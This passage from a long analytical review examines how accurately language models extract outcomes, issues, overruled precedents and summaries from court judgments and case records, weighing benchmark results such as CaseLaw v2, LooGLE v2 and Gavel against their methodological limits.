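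The comparison with people somewhat favors the model, because the students were undergraduates whose work Zambrano describes as frequently inconsistent and error-prone. They also covered fewer rulings. For the outcome before appeal, they covered 359 and the model covered 490. Zambrano treated outcomes as objective and did not have a second expert check the reference answers.

Zambrano also checked only the outcomes. The model extracted about thirty other facts for each case, including whether a parent had a history of abuse, neglect or addiction. These are probably harder to get right than the outcome, because a judgment may mention an allegation that the court rejected. Good results on custody outcomes are therefore weak evidence that the model recorded the abuse findings correctly.

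### Listing everything the court decided

Finding one outcome is easier than finding all the questions a court settled. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap general-purpose model, on 328,605 Italian tax-court judgments. They asked it to list the legal issues in each one, meaning the questions the judge decided with reasons. One issue was whether a snail farm that had not yet started producing could deduct the VAT on a tractor.

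Two experts with doctorates in tax law checked a random sample of 50 judgments, listing the issues in each before they looked at the model's list. The model reported 78 issues, and the experts rejected four. Precision was 94.4% against either expert. Recall was lower, at 69.9% against one expert and 82.3% against the other, so the model's main error was missing issues. Dou and colleagues found the same imbalance in summaries of whole case records.

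Part of the shortfall reflects disagreement about what counts as an issue. In the 20 judgments that both experts read, one listed 47 issues and the other listed 37 of the same issues, which gives an F1 of 88.1% between them. Across the judgments each expert read, the model's F1 was 80.3% against one expert and 87.9% against the other, close to the experts' agreement with each other. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the lower recall figure runs from 54% to 88%.

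The instructions also contributed, since they told the model that a judgment typically has one or two main issues. The experts found about two issues per judgment on average, and the model found 1.56. Piccioli and colleagues gave this instruction deliberately, accepting lower recall to reduce invented issues.

Length also mattered, but less obviously than in the experiments with padded text. When the researchers asked for everything at once, the model missed issues in longer judgments that dealt with several. They noticed that its answers tended to be a certain length, whatever the judgment required. When a judgment's reasoning ran to 4,100 characters or more, roughly two pages, they therefore had the model list the issues first, then reread the judgment for each issue to extract the facts, citations and reasoning. Two pages fit in any context window, so the limit seems to be how much the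 model writes in one answer rather than how much it can read. Piccioli and colleagues expect that stronger models would not need this split.

The model also listed the legal sources behind each issue. The experts marked 31 of its 264 citations (11.7%) as fabricated. Twelve of these do not meet the definition of fabrication used here, because they were ideas that appeared in the judgment but that the experts did not accept as legal principles. The other 19, about 7% of all citations, had no basis in the text. Software that compared each citation with those in the judgment removed all but 2 of the 31, along with 7 valid citations, leaving 228. The 2 it missed each combined a number and year found in the judgment with the wrong court.

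For about one citation in five, the model misdescribed why the judge had cited the source. Checking that the numbers and years match cannot detect this error, because the citation itself can be real.

### Canadian decisions and a "saturated" benchmark

The most recent scores for reading court decisions come from *CaseLaw v2*, a set of questions about Canadian cases. Vals AI, which tests language models, made it with Jurisage, a legal technology startup. Each test used roughly 35,000 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the median case in the Supreme Court collection described earlier, but some questions cover several decisions and the count may include the model's own output.

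*CaseLaw v2* is harder than a pure search test. Some questions require an exact excerpt, while others require a calculation, a chronology or a choice of the most relevant precedent. Vals AI publishes only one overall score per model, so outsiders cannot tell how well models did on the excerpt questions alone.

In May 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the best score, 79.31%. GPT 5.1 was second with 73.42%, and GPT 4.1, a model from 2025, was third with 69.88%, ahead of many newer models. The table shows three models from each of four developers, in order of release.

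| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT 4.1: 69.88% | GPT 5.1: 73.42% | GPT 5.5: 66.24% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 63.88% | Gemini 3 Pro: 53.05% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 64.84% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 65.81% | Grok 4.20: 54.45% | Grok 4.3: 79.31% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 62.59% | Claude Opus 4.6: 62.06% | Claude Opus 4.7: 68.38% |

Google's models are unlikely to have become ten points worse at reading judgments and then recovered within a few months, so some of the movement in their scores is probably noise. If the published scores come from the benchmark's test set of 104 questions, a score of 66% has a 95% interval from about 57% to 75%. Comparing models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty somewhat. Since February 2026, Vals AI has run the benchmark several times and combined the results, which reduces the effect of random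 variation in a model's answers but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

Another possible cause is the required answer format. Some questions require the model to answer with only the relevant excerpt, so a model that found the passage but added an explanation might lose marks, though the addition would hardly matter to a lawyer.

According to Vals AI, models commonly identified only part of the relevant section and relied on general knowledge, which their instructions forbade, instead of the documents. Courts often state a rule in one sentence and an exception in the next, so a model that finds only the rule can give the opposite of the right answer. General knowledge of Canadian law may be correct in most cases but wrong about the one in question.

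Vals AI says it has stopped testing new models on *CaseLaw v2* because performance has "saturated", which usually means that models score too close to the maximum for a test to separate them. That was nearly true of the first version of the benchmark, on which models scored almost 90%. On the second version, no model reached 80% and the leader was almost six points ahead of the runner-up, so the usual meaning does not apply.

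The scores look more like a plateau, since most new releases were not improving on older models. This has two possible explanations, with very different implications for a court. Models may still be failing at part of the task, such as finding the whole of a relevant passage. Or some questions may be ambiguous or have faulty reference answers, so that even a perfect reader would score well below 100%. Outsiders can't test this by examining the questions that every leading model gets wrong, because the questions are private. A lawyer should not take "saturated" to mean that models have mastered the task, since the best one still got about a fifth of it wrong on the published figures.

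Keeping the data private helps prevent models from answering from memory. Vals AI also chose decisions issued after the models' training data ended, but this protection weakens over time because newer models may have been trained on the decisions or commentary on them.

A language model grades the answers, and in November 2025 Vals AI changed the grader from GPT 4 Turbo to GPT 5.1, which is also second on the leaderboard. A model may be more lenient towards answers that resemble its own. There is no evidence in the scores that this happened, but the obvious way to rule it out is to measure how often the grader agrees with lawyers, and Vals AI's benchmark page gives no figure for this.

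### Accuracy by length

None of these four studies reports how accuracy changes as judgments get longer, and no other published test on judgments seems to either. The nearest legal evidence is about contracts. Researchers often use a task called legal inference, in which a model decides whether a document supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. A typical statement is that the party receiving confidential information may keep some of it after the agreement ends.

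The documents in these tests are short. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, looked for legal inference datasets with longer documents than ContractNLI, a collection of 607 contracts, and found none. Its longest contract has about 12,000 tokens, half the length of the median Supreme Court case. They tested ten open models without task-specific training. The best, Google's Gemma-4 26B, was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 86.9% for an older and much smaller model trained on such contracts.

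Gemma's F1 was 0.81 on statements the contract supported but 0.44 on statements it contradicted. Contradictions were rare in the data, so the 0.44 score is less stable. Still, the gap suggests that a model may be unreliable for checking whether a document refutes a claim.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) divides contracts by length into three groups of 31. Contracts in the "long" group run from 1,861 to 6,267 words. Even the longest, at about 8,400 tokens, would be short for a court record. Four models scored between 70% and 86% on this group. The study did not test whether differences between the groups were statistically significant, and with 31 contracts in each, only a large difference would be convincing.

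Medical files are more like case files, because they are real records of varying length. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) sorted patient records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens into four groups by length and asked models questions about them. Larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, lost only a little accuracy on the longest records. Accuracy fell sharply for a 7-billion-parameter model and for models with a context window of only 8,192 tokens. The longer records came from different patients than the shorter ones, so length may not be the only cause.

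For much longer inputs, the best comparison is an artificial test. In a master's thesis, *Finding Multiple Needles in Finnish Haystacks*, Ristimäki (2025) planted ten facts in Finnish Wikipedia text and asked ten questions about them, five asking for a stated fact and five needing a small calculation or inference. The smallest input had about 80,000 tokens. The largest was labelled one million tokens but had about 794,000 by the thesis's own count.

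| Model | Smallest input | Largest input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini and GPT had answered all ten questions correctly when given only the short texts containing the facts, so both had lost about 20 points by 80,000 tokens. They lost much less over the next 700,000. The early loss may not come entirely from length. Models did well on the stated facts and worse on the questions that needed reasoning, and their answers were limited to 300 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. With just ten questions, a model that always missed the same two would score 80% at every length. The thesis supports the view that a stated fact remains easy to find even in a very long text, but a case file contains many more passages that could be mistaken for the fact in question than encyclopaedia articles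 do.

### Judgments of several thousand characters

A Chinese judgment of 5,000 characters is between 3,000 and 3,900 tokens. Length alone should cause few errors at that size in a capable current model, because even the small models in the padding experiments described earlier lost most of their accuracy on much longer inputs. The French and Italian results suggest that a model may still report a decision that a later court replaced, or list only two of the three issues the judge decided. Both errors can happen in a judgment of a few pages, so short documents need checking too.

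This is an inference from several studies, none of which measured it directly. The only results here for Chinese judgments come from Fei and colleagues, who tested a small 2024 model with 60 questions on much longer texts. No study has asked a model the same questions about short and long versions of a real judgment, or moved a ruling within one to see whether the position effect appears. None of these tests on judgments separately reported how often a model invents an answer when the judgment contains none, although Roig found that models that are good at finding facts can still do this often. A lawyer who asks a model whether a judgment mentions a limitation period therefore has no published error rate to go by.

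## Connecting distant parts of a judicial opinion

Some questions about a judgment require a reader to combine several passages. To work out which earlier case a court overruled, for example, a reader may need a citation from the opening pages and a short statement near the end, and must set aside what the losing party and the dissenting judges wrote on the same point. In two 2025 tests of this skill on US decisions, the best model got 73% of the answers right in one and 77% of the legal questions right in the other. It is hard to tell how many of the mistakes came from the length of the text.

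### Naming the overruled case

Lawyers have to check that a decision still stands before they rely on it, and most use commercial services such as Shepard's or KeyCite. Stanford RegLab's *The Overruling Dataset* tests a small part of this work with single sentences. In an October 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues gave models whole opinions instead, including concurrences and dissents. They paired 236 Supreme Court decisions with the case or cases that each one overruled, using a list in the Constitution Annotated, an official commentary on the US Constitution.

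Each model received the full text of the overruling decision and one of three questions. Take *Hohn v. United States* (1998), which overruled *House v. Mayo* (1945):

- **Naming:** Which case or cases did *Hohn* overrule?
- **Confirming:** Did *Hohn* overrule *House*? The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the right answer was always "true".
- **Reversed claim:** Did *House* overrule *Hohn*? The right answer was always "false", because a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

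In the naming task, an answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched a human expert's on 98% of a sample. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Naming | Confirming | Reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.31% | 42.37% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.19% | 75.42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.47% | 6.36% | 62.71% |
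| Qwen3-235B | 2.12% | 1.27% | 97.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.85% | 11.86% | 91.95% |

The two leading models are effectively tied at naming the right case, since each score has a margin of error of almost six points. The lowest scores are surprising. Qwen3 named the right case in only 5 of 236 opinions, although it was then among the top three models on LongBench v2, a general ranking of how well models read long documents. A fault in the set-up, such as the required answer format, could partly explain this, but Zhang and colleagues do not discuss one.

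### Three kinds of wrong answer

In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court reconsidered two recent decisions, *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) and *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989), which had restricted what a jury could hear about a murder victim before deciding on a death sentence. The official summary describes both as "wrongly decided" and cites a discussion roughly twenty pages into the case report. One model named only *Gathers* in its answer.

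Zhang and colleagues call this error a missing case. The answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, but the study's scoring rule gives it zero, as it would for an invented case. Distance is a poor explanation for the error, because the Court's verdicts on *Gathers* and *Booth* appear in the same place. The error looks more like those on the Italian tax judgments, where a model listed one or two issues and stopped. A lawyer who relied on the answer could keep citing *Booth* as good law.

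The other two errors come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garland v. Washington* (1914). A court in Washington State had convicted Garland of stealing a $1,000 check. The prosecution had replaced the original charge with a second one, but nobody had formally presented the new charge to him and asked for his plea. His lawyers cited *Crain v. United States* (1896) to argue that this denied him due process. The Court disagreed, holding that a defendant has received due process if he had sufficient notice of the accusation and an adequate chance to defend himself. The summary cites *Rogers v. Peck* (1905) for this rule, then lists *Crain* as "overruled so far as not in accord herewith".

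One model answered *Rogers v. Peck*, which the Court followed in *Garland*, instead of *Crain*, which it overruled. This is a confusion error, in which the model picks a case that the opinion mentions but does not overrule. *Rogers* and *Crain* are easy to confuse because both bear on due process in criminal trials and both appear in *Garland*. To tell them apart, the model has to connect each name with what the Court did with that case.

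Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered *Miles v. Graham* (1925). This counts as a fabrication here because the *Garland* opinion never mentions *Miles*, which the Court decided eleven years later. *Miles* is a real decision about taxing judges' salaries, and the Court abandoned it in 1939. The model may therefore have drawn on overruled cases in its training data instead of the opinion it was given.

Zhang and colleagues treat the *Miles* answer as a failure to reason about time. But the same model rejected 92% of the reversed claims, where the question gives two case names and their dates side by side. It could usually compare two dates when asked to, but it did not do so to check its own answer. A user can compare the dates in seconds, so this is the easiest of the three errors to catch. Someone who had not read the opinion would see nothing wrong with the answer *Gathers* or *Rogers*.

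The study gives examples of each type of error but doesn't report how often each occurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers for the 63 opinions on which it failed the naming task could be mostly half-right, like *Gathers*, or mostly wrong, and the difference would matter a great deal to a court.

### Length, age or reasoning

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on "shallow logical heuristics rather than deep legal comprehension". Their main evidence is that the best models always rejected the reversed claims but often failed to confirm the true ones.

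This contrast is weaker than it looks, because every question within each task has the same right answer. A program that replied "false" to everything would score 0% on confirming and 100% on the reversed claims, which is almost what Qwen3 scored. The study also has no questions about cases that an opinion cites without overruling, such as whether *Garland* overruled *Rogers*. Without them, it is unclear whether a model that answers "true" has understood the opinion or simply tends to agree. *CaseFacts*, a later benchmark by Putta, Devasier and Li, avoids this problem by labelling 6,294 everyday claims about Supreme Court law as supported, refuted or overruled, though it tests claims against precedents and not the reading of one long opinion.

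The two models also made different kinds of errors on the true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" 5 times, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" 3 times and "false" 55 times. GPT-5 scored much higher, but in nearly a quarter of the cases it answered that a precedent had not been overruled when it had. An "unknown" would take up a lawyer's time, but a wrong "false" could lead a lawyer to cite an overruled precedent.

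Gemini's scores on the first two tasks are hard to explain as a failure of comprehension. It named the overruled case in 173 opinions but confirmed the overruling in only 100. So in at least 73 opinions it found the right case unaided but, when given the name, did not confirm that the Court had overruled it. The wording of the question, or the option to answer "unknown", probably caused the discrepancy. Partial overrulings may also have contributed, since overruling *Crain* only "so far as not in accord herewith" leaves some of it in force.

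The answer key may contain a few errors too. The Constitution Annotated's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) warns that some overrulings "must be deduced from the principles of related cases", and that any list will reflect differences of opinion. Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter rule, which requires a majority of the Court to have explicitly said it was overruling the case. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* puts the official total at 232 as of 2020. Zhang and colleagues have 236 pairs, so their rule cannot have excluded many cases. Either the official list's editors have tightened their rule since 2014, or some of the opinions do not state the answer that the models were supposed to find.

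#### Older opinions

Accuracy on the naming task was lower for older decisions, and much lower for GPT-5.

| Model | 1810–1881 (17 pairs) | 1882–1953 (65 pairs) | 1954–2025 (154 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 72% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 25% | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to archaic language, older citation habits and training data that consist mostly of modern texts. That is plausible for GPT-5, which got 6 of the 17 earliest cases right. But Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11 of the same 17, so a model can read these opinions reasonably well. Gemini's scores for the three periods are also too close to establish a trend.

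Another possible explanation is that the models remember the modern cases from training. Textbooks, articles and later judgments discuss the famous modern overrulings at length, so a model trained on them may know that *Payne* overruled *Booth* without reading *Payne*. Decisions from the 1840s get much less of this attention. The study could have tested this by asking the same questions without supplying the opinions, but did not. GPT-5's 82% score on modern cases may therefore partly reflect what it already knew.

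#### No analysis by length

The study reports how long the opinions were and how accurate the models were, but not how accuracy varied with length. The researchers could have calculated this because they had a word count for every opinion.

Length might have interfered directly only through GPT-5's context window. The longest opinion would not fit in the 128,000 tokens that Zhang and colleagues list, and the study does not explain what happened to it. It would fit easily in the 400,000 that Dou and colleagues list. Either way, the results would hardly change. The mean length is 19,368 words, close to the median, so few opinions can be near the 128,000-token limit, yet GPT-5 failed on 68. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a window of a million tokens, failed on almost as many.

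Other details suggest that length is not the main cause. *Garland*, the source of two of the three example errors, takes up only about six pages of the official reports. Of GPT-5's 68 failures, 41 were on decisions from before 1954, which are not obviously longer than modern ones with their several concurrences and dissents. Length could still affect accuracy within each period.

The study shows that the best models of mid-2025, given the whole opinion, produced an incomplete or wrong list of overruled cases more than a quarter of the time. It does not show that an opinion's length affects accuracy. It is also only limited evidence that the models fail at legal reasoning, since the wording of the questions, the models' memory and the answer key could each account for part of the results. Separating the causes would take a design like the padding experiments described earlier, in which the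 models answer the same question from the key paragraphs alone and then from the full opinion.

### Masked citations in *LooGLE v2*

*LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made that kind of comparison, though on financial reports. GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions correctly when it received only the necessary figures and formulas, and 71% when it had to find the figures in full company reports.

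Their benchmark also has two law tasks built from 33 US cases. The researchers replaced citations in each case with placeholders, then asked the model to choose the source for a given placeholder from a library of candidates. In one task the missing source is a statute, and the library includes the other provisions from the same section of the code. In the other it is a precedent, and the library consists of the decisions that the case cites.

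In one example the missing precedent is *Porter v. Nussle* (2002), which requires prisoners to use the prison's own complaints procedure before suing. A model must work out from the text around the gap what legal point the court was making, then search the library, which comes after the whole case, for a decision that settled that point. Many of the candidates will concern related points, because the court cited them in the same case.

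| Model or method | Statutes | Precedents | Both law tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 81.7% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.1% | 52.4% | 49.0% |
| o3-mini | 33.3% | 52.4% | 44.6% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 35.0% | 46.8% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 20.6% | 19.2% |

The combined figures for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are based on 186 questions on statutes and 267 on precedents, counts inferred from the published scores.

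GPT-4.1 also had the benchmark's best overall score, 59.2%, but that score averages the law tasks with others on finance, computer games and program code, so it understates how accurately the model reads legal documents.

BM25, a decades-old method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, got 42% of the answers right by comparing the text around each gap with the candidates. The reasoning model o3-mini scored only slightly higher. A good part of the test can therefore be solved by matching words, without understanding the text, so GPT-4.1's 35-point lead over BM25 is a better sign of its ability to connect passages than its raw score. BM25 also scored lower on statutes than on precedents, so the difference between the two tasks probably reflects how alike neighbouring provisions are.

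The other models may have scored low for reasons unrelated to legal skill. When an input was too long for a model, the researchers cut out the middle. Inputs in the benchmark average about 250,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 could accept only 64,000. The case comes before the library of candidates, so this cut removes the end of the case and the first candidates, sometimes including the right one. The researchers also capped answers at 512 tokens, which leaves little room for models that normally write out long reasoning before they answer.

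Reasoning did help some small models on the same texts. When He and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step before answering, its score rose from 22.6% to 32.8% on statutes and from 16.9% to 36.0% on precedents. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, but two other small models did not. Because the inputs were no shorter, the gains suggest that the models that improved had originally failed partly because of how they used the text.

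*LooGLE v2* reports accuracy by length, and GPT-4.1's accuracy drops noticeably beyond 128,000 tokens. But these results combine all ten tasks, which He and colleagues acknowledge differ in average length, so accuracy may fall at some lengths only because the tasks there are harder. They do not publish separate results by length for law.

### Later models

*SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from that of the overruling study, tested newer models on a sample of 500 *LooGLE v2* questions.

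| Model | Input limit (tokens) | Law questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,000,000 | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 79.1% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1-chat | 128,000 | 76.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 72.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 200,000 | 62.0% | 42.5% |

If the sample keeps the proportions of the full benchmark, it has fewer than 120 law questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's true accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from about 80% to 92%. GPT-4.1 scored nearly four points lower on the sample than on the full benchmark, which suggests how much the choice of questions can affect scores. He and colleagues used cases published after 2024 to keep them out of models' training data, but this is a weaker safeguard for Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025.

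Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the law questions depended heavily on how it read the documents. For the result in the table, it received each document in one piece, with the middle removed when the text was too long, and scored 62.0%. The SCOUT researchers also had the same model work as an agent that searched the file, read selected parts and answered from notes tied to their place in the text, and it scored 86.7%. The earlier mistakes therefore can't all have come from an inability to follow legal reasoning. But being able to search the file was not enough by itself, because Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, could also search the documents and scored 61.2%.

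Published results on the overruling test seem to cover only five models from 2025. Current models would probably do better at naming overruled cases, since Gemini 3 Pro outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on the masked citations, but how much better is unknown.

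## Summarising a whole case record

To summarise a lawsuit, a model has to read dozens of documents, follow how the dispute developed and decide what is worth including. The most detailed test of this is Gavel, which Dou and colleagues at Georgia Tech published in 2026. They had 12 models from 2025 summarise the records of US civil rights cases and compared the results with summaries written by experts. No model covered, on average, more than 60% of what the experts had included, and every model covered less in the longest cases than in the shortest.

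### The cases and the checklist

The cases come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website that publishes court documents alongside expert summaries. Dou and colleagues chose 100 of them, 20 each at about 32,000, 64,000, 128,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. They took 83 from 2025 so that the cases were less likely to be in the models' training data. This makes the sample unusual, with more than half of the cases about the powers of the president or a state governor (34) or immigration (21), and only four about conditions in prisons or jails.

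The researchers used a checklist of 26 items to compare any two summaries. It covers basic facts such as the filing date, the parties and the judge, as well as the legal basis of the claims, the remedies sought, the main motions and rulings, appeals, related cases, court decrees, settlements, the reports of any court-appointed monitor, and the facts behind the dispute. An item has several values about three-quarters of the time. For example, a plaintiff may seek four remedies, and a court may make six rulings.

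Two small models do the scoring. OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B extracts the values for each item from both summaries, and Google's Gemma3 27B decides which values match. An item counts only if it appears in at least one of the summaries. An earlier version of the checklist method counted an item missing from both as a correct match, so summaries of simple cases earned points for the many items that didn't apply.

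### Scoring one checklist by hand

Suppose prisoners sue over the heat in their cells. Five of the 26 items appear in at least one of the two summaries.

| Item | Expert's summary | Model's summary | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing date | 4 March 2025 | 4 March 2025 | 1 |
| Judge | Maria Lopez | Judge Lopez | 0.5 |
| Remedies sought | injunction, damages, legal fees | injunction, damages | 0.8 |
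| Court rulings | refused to dismiss the case, granted an injunction | refused to dismiss the case, granted an injunction, certified a class action | 0.8 |
| Settlement terms | new ventilation, weekly medical visits | none | 0 |

An item with one value scores 1 for a match, 0.5 if one version contains the other, and 0 otherwise. An item with several values gets an F1 score. For the remedies, precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, so the F1 score is 0.8.

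The first version of the paper averaged the item scores:

checklist score = 100 × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here m is the score of an item and n is the number of items that count. The example scores 100 × 3.1 / 5, or 62.

The newest version pools the values from all the items before calculating precision, recall and F1. The model gave seven values, the expert gave nine, and 5.5 match if the judge's name counts as half. Precision is 5.5/7, or 0.79, recall is 5.5/9, or 0.61, and F1 is 0.69. The pooled score is higher because the settlement, which the model left out, now accounts for two of nine values instead of one of five items.

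The overall score then adds two smaller parts:

overall score = 0.9 × [(1 − r) × checklist + r × other facts] + 0.1 × style

"Other facts" is an F1 score for details outside the checklist, and r is the share of the expert's summary that these details take up, which averages 11%. "Style" measures how closely the writing resembles the expert's. If the example had a checklist score of 69, a score of 20 for other facts, a style score of 70 and an r of 0.1, its overall score would be about 64.5.

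### What the models left out

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best checklist F1, at 59.1 (precision 66.6, recall 55.3), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 56.9 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 56.3. The best open-weight model, GPT-oss 20B, scored 52.8. The table compares the shortest cases (about 32,000 tokens) with the longest (about 512,000).

| Summary by | Precision, shortest | Precision, longest | Recall, shortest | Recall, longest | Words, shortest | Words, longest |
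|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4 | 68.1 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 405 | 560 |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 960 | 840 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 584 | 767 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 537 | 567 |
| Experts | | | | | 470 | 1,339 |

On the longest cases, all four models had far higher precision than recall. They were more likely to omit something the experts had included than to add something the experts had left out.

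The experts' summaries were almost three times as long for the longest cases as for the shortest, while the models' summaries hardly grew. So part of the loss in recall probably comes from how much the models wrote, not how well they read, as with the Italian tax judgments. But writing more was not enough, since GPT-5's summaries of the longest cases were 50% longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's and its recall was only about three points higher.

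The models did best on facts that have a single value. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date, 0.83 on whether the case was a class action and 0.80 on the judge's name. It scored between 0 and 0.12 on three items about settlements, and it also did badly on related cases. The settlement scores rest on few cases, because settlements are rare in a sample of mostly recent lawsuits. But a lawyer who asks how a case ended would want the settlement terms more than the filing date.

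The models also left out details within items that they did cover. On the project's web page, Dou and colleagues note that many recent models omit the names of people and organisations. One summary did not name the companies being sued, and others did not name the US president.

### Omission and fabrication

Dou and colleagues conclude that omission is a bigger problem than fabrication, because precision is consistently higher than recall. On average, precision was higher for ten of the 12 models, all except GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the shortest cases, however, five of the six commercial models had recall at least as high as their precision, so the imbalance occurs mainly in long records.

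Low precision also does not prove that a model made something up, because Gavel compares each summary with the expert's summary rather than the documents. In the invented example, the court may well have certified the class action. If the expert left this out as too minor, the model loses precision for a true statement.

This happened in one of the real cases. A Palestinian woman in immigration detention in Texas asked a federal court to order her release, and a magistrate judge recommended it on 27 June 2025. The expert's summary stops at 1 July, before the district judge had decided. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both also reported that the district judge sent the matter back to the magistrate judge on 16 July. This was the most important development after the recommendation, but nothing in the expert's summary matches it.

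Fabrication must therefore be rarer than the precision figures suggest, though Gavel does not measure how rare. Gavel also reports how often Gemini 2.5 Pro left out or added details for each item. The median across items is 76.5% for omissions and 26.5% for additions in the paper's text, but 70% and 59% in its chart. Omissions are more common in both, but the size of the gap is unclear.

### How much of the decline comes from length

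Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell from 61.8 on the shortest cases to 51.9 on the longest, while GPT-5's rose from 50.4 to 53.0. GPT-5 started much lower because its summaries of short cases were twice as long as the experts' and full of details the experts had left out. The experts wrote longer summaries for longer cases, so more of GPT-5's details matched theirs and its precision rose by 16 points. This more than offset a 12-point drop in recall, so the overall score alone gives the false impression that GPT-5 summarised long cases as well as short ones.

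The newest version of the paper gives two overall scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro across all lengths, 55.4 in the chart and 51.0 in the text. The lower score is left over from the first version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 4.7 points between the shortest and longest cases in the first version and by 9.9 in the newest. The new way of calculating the checklist score probably explains most of these differences. The fall in recall is a better guide to the decline with length than either figure.

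#### Cut documents

When a record was too long for a model, the researchers cut the ends off the documents. The two Claude models, which could read 200,000 tokens, received shortened versions of every case in the two longest groups, and GPT-5 received shortened versions of the longest group. Most open-weight models could read no more than about 130,000 tokens. Gemma3 27B's recall fell from 50.2 to 24.1, but it is unclear how much of this drop was due to the missing text.

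Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 could take in the whole record at every length. Their recall still fell by 14 to 18 points, so cutting records to fit is not the only cause of the decline. The Claude models lost 20 and 21 points. In the longest group, Claude Opus 4.1 could take in at most about 40% of a typical record, yet its recall was slightly higher than that of GPT-4.1, which had all of it. Fitting the whole record into the window evidently did not ensure that GPT-4.1 used it well.

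#### Older cases and small groups

The longest cases also tend to be older than the shortest. A lawsuit takes about a year and a half to produce 512,000 tokens of documents, so 14 of the 20 longest cases date from before 2025. Older cases have had more time to produce appeals, decrees and settlements, which models score badly on. Older cases are also more likely to appear in training data, which would help the models. Dou and colleagues did not separate these effects from the effect of length.

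With 20 cases in each group, chance could also affect the results, and the paper gives no margins of error. If the scores of individual cases had a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about seven points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall of 9.9 points would then be larger than chance alone would normally produce, but GPT-5's rise of 2.6 points would not.

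### How far to trust the grader

Because the grader makes mistakes, a checklist score of 59 does not mean that 59% of a summary is right. Dou and colleagues had four US undergraduates list the checklist values in 40 expert summaries, and the lists made by the grader, GPT-oss 20B, scored 64.4 for agreement with theirs on the checklist scale. The students' agreement with each other on the ten longest summaries was 83.6, which may be too high because they were correcting lists that GPT-5 had drawn up. A very good summary that used different words from the expert's would therefore probably score well below 100. This affects all 12 models, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

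GPT-oss 20B's style ratings are weaker still, agreeing with the human ratings barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.16). But style makes up only a tenth of the overall score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first whenever content counted for at least a quarter of it.

The grader benefits greatly from having the expert's summary to compare against. Without such a reference, models are poor at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight model-based grader designs on pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with an error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the graders scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Even the best design reached only 0.68 on omissions of critical facts. A lawyer who asks a model whether a summary is accurate may therefore get useful information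 about wrong statements but almost none about missing ones.

### Newer models on medical records

The newest models tested in Gavel date from August 2025. For the models of late 2026, the closest comparison is with medical files. Like case records, these files contain many dated entries, record disagreements between professionals, and can have later entries that replace earlier ones.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks models on such files in *MLCR-AA*. The test comes from Wisedocs, which works on medical claims documents. According to Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work*, the test uses ten invented patients, each with a record of 50 to 150 visit summaries totalling 25,000 to 64,000 tokens. The ranking uses only the difficult questions. Some require judgment about the whole record, such as why a patient has not been able to return to work. Others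 combine two requests, such as listing the patient's operations and counting the physiotherapy sessions that followed.

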